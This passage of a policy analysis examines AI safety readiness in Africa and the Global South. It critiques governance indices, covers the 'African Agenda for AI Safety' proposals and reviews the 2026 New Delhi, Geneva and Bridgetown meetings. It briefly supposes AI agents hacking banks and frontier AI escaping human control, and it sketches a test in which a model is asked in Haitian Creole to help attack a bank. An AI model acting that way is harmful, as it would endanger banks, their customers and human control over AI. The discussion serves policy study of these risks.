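The second index mostly measures rights, such as whether people can find out that a government used an algorithm on them and whether anyone enforces the rules. South Africa published a national AI policy framework for comment in 2024, during the period the researchers covered. The framework was still a draft that the government couldn't implement, which may partly explain the low score. The two indices therefore differ largely because the first measures participation in the politics and science of AI safety,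 while the second measures how well a state protects its citizens at home.

Neither index measures whether a state can test a model. Nigeria scores higher than Singapore and China in the second. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* says the researchers praised Nigeria's plans for AI literacy, its training scheme for three million people and a 2023 data protection law that requires a parent's consent before anyone processes a child's data. These are good reasons for a high score on responsible AI, but Singapore, which ran the Network's multilingual test, would still be a more obvious choice than Nigeria for that work.

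### How 11 African countries became 26.8 percent

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for African readiness for AI safety in its abstract, which reports that "only 26.8% of states measured" showed concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. Several of the researchers, including Segun and Adams, work for the think tank that produces the index.

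That edition had 19 subject areas, one of which was "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". For each country, researchers looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions, and work by non-state actors such as universities and charities. A country counted as active if they found at least one. Of the 41 African countries in the index, 11 (26.8 percent) counted as active. Africa's average score on this subject was the lowest of any region.

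The word "states" is misleading, because a country could count even if only a university had acted and not its government. The standard for evidence was also low. Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three kinds, but the framework that Segun and colleagues describe there is a passage in its digital masterplan that calls for a future AI strategy to keep systems safe. They also describe a policy under preparation in Ghana, a report by Morocco's human rights council, and Rwanda's national AI policy.

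On the other hand, the figure could miss real activity. The paper covered 41 of Africa's 54 countries, so the true share for the continent could have been from 20 percent, if none of the other 13 had done anything, to 44 percent, if all of them had. The evidence ran from November 2021 to November 2023, so it missed South Africa's 2024 framework, and even the latest of it was nearly two years old when the paper came out in August 2025.

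Many African countries already have older laws that can cover some uses of AI. Segun and colleagues count 36 countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. A data protection office can investigate a lending app that misuses phone records, even if the country has no AI strategy. But Segun and colleagues warn that enforcement is weak, and give predatory lending as an example of what it fails to stop.

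### Five proposals and what has happened since

In the same paper, Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Kenya had joined the Network through its technology envoy, but it was the only member without an institute. They made five proposals:

1. Governments should base AI safety policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities that AI affects.
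2. Africa should set up its own AI Safety Institute, which would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people about AI and its risks.
4. Researchers should build an early warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
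5. The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The forum would publish an annual report on incidents and gaps in governance, draft model regulations, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 members. Collective bargaining may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a company can ignore a single country such as Malawi much more easily than a whole continent. It is also probably the hardest part, because members that already have deals with Microsoft or Huawei would have to risk them.

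The finding about institutes is out of date because Kenya now has a safety institute, which Adan and colleagues described in 2026. Adan and Wiaterek also co-wrote the agenda paper, so the two accounts probably differ more because the situation changed than because they define an institute differently. Kenya's institute does not meet their call for a continental one.

Language testing has also advanced. *AfriGuard* covers ten African languages, but it cannot alert people when a fake video is spreading in Oromo.

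The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI offers some evidence on literacy. It found signs of implementation for about 66 percent of African frameworks on labour and skills, the only subject on which the continent beat the world average. For ethics and sustainability, the rate was about 20 percent. Governments seem to find it easier to train people to use AI than to restrain those who deploy it, perhaps because training is popular and nobody objects to it. The first proposal, on rights, is therefore likely to be the slowest to implement. Only 21 percent of the 170 African framework cases in the index are legally enforceable.

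The number of policies has grown quickly. In the first edition of its index, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) found national AI strategies in 39 percent of countries. In the second, 54 percent had a national policy "or equivalent framework", a slightly looser category. Countries in the Global South went from covering an average of 2.5 of the index's topics to 4.7, while those in the Global North went from 8.2 to 11.1. Coverage grew proportionally faster in the Global South, by 88 percent compared with 35 percent, but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

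### The UN panel's brief on capacity

The UN panel returned to the subject in its second thematic brief, published in November 2026, just before the Bridgetown summit. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's network of innovation staff, gives the main finding as "more than one pathway to AI capacity". A country can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. The panel wants governments to consider the problem they need to solve and the resources they have before choosing the technology. Tools for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

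A ministry can use AI to identify diseased cassava leaves without the country having its own frontier model. It needs photographs of cassava, some rented computing power and people who can maintain the software.

The panel also found that data and the rules for managing it have the "highest reuse value" but currently attract the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Chips lose value within a few years, whereas a carefully checked collection of medical questions in Hausa can help adapt one model this year and test a different one later, provided its owners keep part of it private so that developers can't train on the answers. Data may attract less money because its benefits are spread among many users, while a minister can get public credit for opening a data centre.

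The panel recommends that countries develop safety tests with native speakers, because models' protections are weaker in some languages. The Network's trouble with Malay and Telugu supports this recommendation. Developing such tests is also one of the few parts of readiness that a poor country can build without first buying much hardware. The agenda paper made much the same recommendation a year earlier, and one of its co-authors, Tegawendé Bissyandé, now sits on the UN panel.

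The brief's figures on institutions come from the OECD. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83 percent of OECD countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment. At least 44 percent of members (83 − 39) therefore have such a body but don't require the assessment.

The OECD's figures cover mostly rich countries, so the gap between having an institution and using it is not unique to the Global South. The gap is also a reason to doubt any index that awards points for the existence of an office. In Boechat's account, the panel gives no matching figures for Africa or South Asia, and the OECD's figures don't show how far behind a country like Malawi is.

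The panel's brief seems too hopeful in claiming that countries which build narrow systems or adapt open models can "sidestep many AI risks" while preparing to share in the benefits, as long as frontier models have effective guardrails. The claim holds for risks that come from a country's own use of AI. A cassava tool, for example, won't be used as a companion by a lonely teenager or produce a false medical diagnosis. But choosing such systems doesn't protect a country from foreign criminals who use frontier models. The brief is mainly about the capacity to benefit from AI, and withstanding other people's use of it requires different spending, such as on incident response teams and fraud investigators.

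States also need money to build the capacity to assess and govern AI. In a 2025 report to the General Assembly, the United Nations set out ways to finance capacity-building, including the proposed Global Fund on AI. The report's title describes the options as voluntary, so poor countries can't count on the money when they budget.

### Weak institutions as part of the risk

Some people treat readiness as a matter for development agencies, separate from the science of what AI can do. Others hold that the same hazard does more harm where institutions are weak, so nobody can estimate the risk without considering those institutions. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reported the panel's warning that AI is advancing much faster than governments' capacity to regulate it, and that governments without scientific evidence will fall further behind.

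This view is largely right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the same faulty algorithm wrongly stops the benefits of 1,000 people in each of two countries. In country A, the agency has to tell people that it used an algorithm, and an appeals office restores their money after one month. In country B, nobody knows about the algorithm, and payments resume only when a journalist uncovers the error a year later.

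- Country A: 1,000 people × 1 month = 1,000 months of lost benefits
- Country B: 1,000 people × 12 months = 12,000 months of lost benefits

The hazard and the exposure are the same in the countries, but the harm differs by a factor of 12. An assessor who leaves out the appeals office will badly misjudge the harm in at least one of them.

But an assessor can't assume that a readiness score measures vulnerability. Used this way, the Beijing index would make South Africa slightly less vulnerable than Norway, which few people would believe. The index also counts incidents as part of readiness, so multiplying its score by a measure of hazard would count some of the hazard twice.

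A better method would be to choose, for each harm, the few indicators that affect how badly it hurts people. For welfare algorithms, one is whether the government has to disclose the systems it uses. Only 18 percent of countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI require this. For bank fraud, one might be the number of incident response teams, and for a chatbot that gives medical advice, whether anyone has tested it in the languages patients speak. For all three, this method would leave out the number of AI safety patents as irrelevant.

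A strong state can also cause the harm itself. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries. It documented AI uses that pose an unacceptable risk in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Kenya and Ghana are among Africa's six highest scorers. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about police face recognition in Uganda, where the police said the cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A well-staffed ministry protects people from foreign fraudsters, but it can also watch the same people more efficiently. Assessors therefore need to ask who controls an institution as well as how capable it is.

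### Whose rules count as ready

The other worry is that these indices mostly measure how closely a country resembles Norway or Britain. The rankings in the Global Index on Responsible AI partly support this. Eight of the top ten countries belong to the European Union, and the other two are Norway and Britain. The EU's AI Act gives even a small member state such as Latvia detailed, binding rules without it having to write its own. In the Global South, 78 percent of the framework cases in the index are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

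Copying European rules may not help. Okolo and Raji cite critics who argue that the EU's approach can clash with other countries' social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. The African Union's strategy sorts risks by type, into environmental risks, risks from AI systems themselves (such as bias), structural risks (such as unemployment), and risks to African values. A researcher who looked only for the EU's four levels of risk would not find them there and might conclude that the African Union had not considered risk.

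Even people who know the problem with judging a country by standards set elsewhere find it hard to avoid. Okolo and Raji criticise a Nigerian AI bill because it doesn't sort risks into levels as the EU does, and because it lacks the OECD's principles on sustainability and inclusive growth. These criticisms may be fair, but they show how quickly comparing a bill with existing rules becomes comparing it with rich countries' rules, because those are the most detailed ones available.

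Some poorer countries outscore richer ones on the index, however. Brazil and Chile score well above the United States, and the Kyrgyz Republic comes second in Asia, ahead of South Korea and Singapore. Nigeria earned credit for a general data protection law, so the researchers evidently count more than AI-specific documents. Nearly every African government also supports UNESCO's Recommendation, one of the index's two foundations. Someone who loses a benefit because of a software error needs a way to appeal in Lagos as much as in Oslo, so it is fair to give a country a low score for lacking one, whoever wrote the standard.

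The charge fits the Beijing index better, because its participation pillar rewards countries for joining groups that aren't open to all of them. The index therefore partly measures which countries were invited. According to UN Geneva (2024), only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the leading AI initiatives outside the UN.

People also disagree about what countries should be preparing for. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that since 2019 the UN has treated AI adoption as a condition of development and has favoured private investment and the free flow of data across borders. On this view, "readiness" prepares a country to be a good customer for AI. In its November brief, the panel tells governments to start from their own problems and encourages them to build local expertise, which answers part of the criticism. But the panel still assumes that nearly every country should be using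 more AI.

The last danger is that low scores become a reason to make countries wait for a say in AI governance. This is difficult to document, since nobody announces that they left a government out because of its rank. The World Internet Conference's report, which Zeng co-led, describes differences in governance capacity as an obstacle to international cooperation. It proposes a system centred on the UN that includes every country, but someone else could easily use the same observation to argue that the well-prepared countries should write the rules first and let the others join later.

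A body that tests dangerous models needs members who can keep secrets and run the tests properly, and a government with no technical staff would contribute little to that work. But deciding what to test requires different knowledge. A rule that every member of the Network must first have an institute would have excluded Kenya, and the other members were poorly placed to write Kenya's test tasks on local frauds.

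## Three meetings of 2026: New Delhi, Geneva and Bridgetown

Governments without a safety institute can still attend AI summits, and the 2026 meetings in New Delhi, Geneva and Bridgetown gave poorer countries a chance to say what assessors should examine. Such meetings produce many statements, but they change how people assess risk only if someone later runs a test or releases data that they otherwise would not have.

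### New Delhi: promises from companies

The most useful result of New Delhi for assessors was the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, in which leading developers promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks of performance in many languages. Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission said that all of the developers had accepted both commitments, according to dig.watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), a record of a summit session.

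Usage data would help measure exposure and show whether Africa has few recorded AI incidents because of low use or poor reporting. Suppose developers' data showed that Nigeria had a tenth as many users as Britain, but incident databases held a hundredth as many incidents from Nigeria as from Britain (both figures are invented). Nigeria's recorded incidents per user would then be a tenth of Britain's, which would suggest poor reporting more than unusually safe AI.

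The value of the promises depends on details that developers could easily get wrong or avoid. A company could release one figure for the whole of Africa, or publish a benchmark that measures grammar but not safety. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics and safety at the technology firm Cognizant, told the same session that "there is no penalty of not being safe". He was speaking about the industry in general, but his remark also applies to these promises.

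### A network for countries without institutes

On 20 February five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which is separate from the Network of government institutes. The founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, which reviewed the International AI Safety Report; a centre for responsible AI at the Indian university IIT Madras; the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the Global Index on Responsible AI; the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio; and the International Innovation Corps, which works on development projects.

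Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Civil society groups could fill part of the gap because they work close to where people use AI and can notice risks that a laboratory test would miss. Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

1. benchmarks for AI in several languages
2. a classification of gender-related harms, as a basis for better incident records
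3. work on public procurement, so that governments can use the results of evaluations when they buy AI
4. methods of evaluation that suit the Global South, including a study of effects on labour markets
5. evaluations of whether language models meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

The fifth project could help fill the gap in the International AI Safety Report's evidence on harmful medical answers. The third may have the most practical effect, because a ministry buying a chatbot can withhold payment until the seller shows test results.

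Five projects in a year is a lot for a new group. Aneja's launch speech gave no budget, although dig.watch reports that Microsoft offered to invest in infrastructure and share data. This help would be welcome, but it could leave the members in the position Adan and colleagues described, designing evaluations they can run only with someone else's resources.

Scale is another difficulty. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, asked how anyone could extend careful work with local communities to thousands of languages and repeat it as models change. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said Masakhane works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that other safety networks were starting at the same time in Africa, in China and through the UN, and wanted them to coordinate on problems that cross borders.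 This seems sensible, because too few people can check a safety test in Wolof for several networks to compete for them.

### What African participants asked for

In New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a hazard that translated tests can miss. In some local languages, she said, people express "waters have broken", the sign that a birth is starting, with words that literally mean "thrown away water". A health chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency. A test translated from English might not reveal this problem, because the translator could choose a clearer phrase than a frightened relative would use.

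Chair gave a stranger example, warning that farming tools that speak with a man's voice might increase violence against women where inequality between the sexes is high. A study would have to show whether this happens, but a safety team in California would be unlikely to consider the question.

The next session, a roundtable on safe AI in Africa, produced more specific requests. According to dig.watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that African scientists need access to models to evaluate them. Anyone can pay to send questions to a commercial model, but institutes in a few rich countries also test some models before release. Similar access would let Kenyan researchers find a fault that appears in Swahili before millions of people used the model, and would let Kenya's institute do more than review answers that others have generated.

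Chinasa Okolo, who now works on AI policy at the UN's digital office, asked for better records of harm from AI. Okolo said that searching existing incident databases for "Africa" returns material about African Americans. As an example of harm, Okolo cited automated grading systems that had caused problems for African university students. Okolo also wanted African safety institutes, designed around local needs instead of copied from the American standards agency.

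Even a better database would miss victims who don't know that AI was involved. Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance presented a survey in which 75 percent of South Africans knew very little about AI.

Jonathan Shock also announced at the roundtable that the University of Cape Town was starting an African Compute Initiative to give researchers at universities across the continent shared processors and cloud services. Thigo supported this sort of cooperation and told African countries to "stop competing" over who builds the best data centres.

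Okolo said sellers were "bombarding" African governments with AI systems they often didn't need, and that hospitals, teachers' pay and a reliable electricity grid would solve many problems better. Assessors who check only whether a welfare algorithm is safe are assuming that the ministry should have one.

Thigo argued that the real existential threats to Africa are the immediate ones, to democracy, social harmony and human agency, but that some scientists should still study AI that escapes human control. Election disinformation can do more damage where courts and newspapers are weak. But calling both kinds of danger "existential" makes them harder to compare, because a country can recover from a bad election, while extinction is permanent. Assessors would do better to estimate the two separately.

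### Geneva: five days to read the evidence

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July, gave the UN panel a formal audience for its findings. The panel's Preliminary Report helped to set the agenda, according to The Hitavada's *‘Will humanity shape AI or let it shape us?’* (2026). "For the first time, every country has a seat at the table," Guterres said in the article, adding that countries now had a shared base of evidence.

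It probably helped less than this suggests. The panel published on a Wednesday and the meeting opened the following Monday. The organisers must have settled most of the programme by then. Delegations had two full working days to read a long scientific document, get advice from their ministries and decide what to say. That would be hard for France and nearly impossible for a ministry with one official working on AI.

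Participants discussed the findings under four themes: opportunities, AI divides, safety, and human rights. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* lists three points Guterres took from the panel's work: the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over it, and the persuasiveness of AI-generated falsehoods. Concentration of power concerns the Global South, but the list omits the panel's findings on language and on evidence from rich countries. Guterres's priorities for governance were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

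Participants went further on readiness, saying that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. Aneja, who also spoke there, called the lack of capacity for oversight one of the least-discussed AI divides. Lacina Koné, head of the digital development alliance Smart Africa, said people wanted better jobs, health and education more than better AI. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister and co-chair of the safety discussion, argued that countries can use shared standards and evidence to connect their different approaches without making their rules uniform.

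The panel's November brief on capacity may partly reflect what members heard in Geneva, but the panel chooses its own subjects, and its July report had already discussed many of the same issues. ITU describes no procedure for governments to send the panel a question and expect an answer. Such a procedure would probably help a small state more than another speech, and the panel could still refuse requests for a particular conclusion.

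Attending meetings also costs money. Linda Bonyo, who runs the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi, complained that too many discussions of AI governance take place in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities.

### What civil society demanded

Three days before the Dialogue opened, two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published a much more radical view. They said AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and that the emerging order "lacks legitimacy". In their account, a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply poorly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water without a say in the result. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists five demands:

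- end "AI extractivism"
- apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities
- deal with companies' impunity in the production of data and AI
- design rules for data that deliver fairness between countries
- invest in public computing power for the world

The second demand comes from climate diplomacy, where it means that all states have duties, but those that did more to cause the problem and can better afford to fix it must do more. Applying it to AI would raise the awkward question of how to classify China, which has the lighter duties of a developing country under the UN climate treaty but is home to some of the companies that the coalitions say dominate AI. Negotiators would need a new list of each state's duties, perhaps based on computing power instead of income.

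The coalitions also count different harms from most assessors. The International AI Safety Report and the Network assess what a finished model might do, while the coalitions start earlier, with the people who label the training data and the communities near the mine. On this view, AI can harm a Congolese village where nobody has used a chatbot. Low adoption doesn't protect people from this sort of harm, and any exposure figure based on the number of users would miss it.

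The coalitions' claim about concentration fits the UN panel's figures on supercomputers fairly well, although the panel counted machines by location rather than by who controls them, as the coalitions do. Their claim that the South bears a disproportionate share of the costs is harder to check, because the panel published no environmental figures by country.

### Bridgetown: a framework within a year

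The summit in Barbados on 23 November was smaller and dealt more directly with safety. Global Issues reported beforehand that the organisers expected some 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, and heads of AI safety institutes. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (谭, 2026). Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, sent video messages.

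Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. According to allAfrica, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply these measures. Gill had said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Xinhua reported that Guterres also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

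EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted both evaluations that countries can compare and stronger national capacity to test whether AI works safely in local settings. These two parts of the plan are hard to combine. If every country used the same translated prompts, the scores would look comparable but would contain errors like the ones in the Network's Malay test. A score of 90 percent in Kenya could mean something quite different from 90 percent in India if each country wrote its own prompts. One solution would be for all countries to run a common set of prompts and a local set, and publish the two scores separately.

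The timetable also looks tight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to persuade governments to do most of the work. The day after the summit, Guterres repeated the request to the Security Council, asking for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The United States has a veto there and had already called the UN panel an overreach.

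Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said the switch "has to be a condition of the sale."

These two measures deal with different risks. The switch would help if a model that Barbados had bought began to malfunction, provided hospitals and banks could manage without it. It would not stop an agent attacking from a server in another country. Making the company pay might help with that, because it would give the company a reason to prevent the attack. But Barbados would need investigators who could prove whose agent it was and a court that could collect the money.

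Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could probably afford to lose the sale. Macron proposed something similar for a much larger market, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell. Thigo had said in New Delhi that African governments could demand safety benchmarks and audits because companies want African customers. Caribbean states would have a better chance than Barbados alone if they bought AI jointly, with the same conditions in every contract, and they could start without waiting for a UN framework.

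### Money and computing power

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's report mentions no sum, deadline or donor. The Global Fund is still a proposal, but the UN supports a network of 27 centres for AI capacity-building in five regions, EconoTimes reported.

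Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. This was more modest than the public computing that the civil society coalitions had demanded in July. Even a small pool could support a lot of testing. A hundred GPUs running all year would supply 876,000 GPU-hours (100 × 8,760). The broad benchmark that Dias described took about 19,500 GPU-hours for the open models, so the pool could repeat that run about 45 times a year.

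A pool that size wouldn't be enough to train a frontier model, and it wouldn't help anyone test a commercial model whose weights are secret. To test such a model, African and Caribbean evaluators would still need the access that Thigo asked for.

The table separates what people at the three meetings promised or started from what they only asked for.

| Outcome | Meeting | Who has to act | Status |
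|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data and multilingual benchmarks | New Delhi | AI companies | Promised |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | New Delhi | Five founding organisations | Launched, with five projects |
| African Compute Initiative | New Delhi | University of Cape Town | Announced |
| Five demands on extraction, duties and data | Geneva | Governments and companies | Demanded by civil society |
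| Risk-management framework | Bridgetown | UN member states | Proposed, within a year |
| Regional pools of GPUs | Bridgetown | Governments, companies, foundations | Proposed |
| More investment in capacity | Bridgetown | Governments, companies, funders | Urged in the Call to Action |

The New Delhi meeting produced the firmest promises, but they came from companies and research groups. Most of the proposals from Geneva and Bridgetown required action by governments, which move slowly even when they agree.

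### Did the hosts change the subject?

Someone worried about catastrophic risk could see the year as a loss of focus. Bletchley was about the dangers of frontier models, while New Delhi and Geneva gave much of their time to languages, jobs and access. With more countries raising their own problems, less time was left for the danger that might kill everyone. Smith's message to Bridgetown gives this worry some support. He works for Microsoft, which sells AI, and he said both that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" and that the Global South needed AI to spread faster.

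But the dangers of frontier AI remained on the programme. In New Delhi, AI Safety Connect held a session on the race between developers and the slow progress of safety measures, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the speakers, according to dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). It ran from five to six o'clock on 20 February, exactly when Aneja was launching the Global South network elsewhere at the summit. Delegates had to choose between the two events, so the summit covered both subjects without really connecting them.

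The Bridgetown summit came closer to connecting them. According to 谭, Mottley said that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. Participants asked for both stronger institutions in the Global South and an international effort to keep frontier AI under human control. The Finnish government had issued a call with Norway for control of frontier models. After the summit, it said that the meeting had heeded the call and had also paid attention to sharing AI's benefits more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. By then, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call.

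In New Delhi, Thigo offered one explanation for why Finland and Barbados might want similar things. He said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". By that definition Finland is in the Global South of AI, since it too depends on models that others build and that it can't easily inspect. Finland has far better defences than Barbados, but both have little control over the hazard.

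The host country was also only one influence on the agenda. Guterres opened the Bridgetown summit by citing recent outages and cyberattacks, and developers' own warnings about their systems. If the summit had been held in Oslo that week, it would also have discussed the dangers of frontier AI, but it might have spent less time on Caribbean creoles, which Guterres named among the languages in which models perform worse and can be less safe.

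Even in Bridgetown, the organisers put access, inclusion and languages in a separate roundtable. Connecting the two subjects in an assessment would require a different kind of test, in which someone asks a frontier model in Haitian Creole for help attacking a Caribbean bank, records whether it refuses, and then finds out how long the bank would take to recover. None of the outcomes in the table requires anyone to run such a test.
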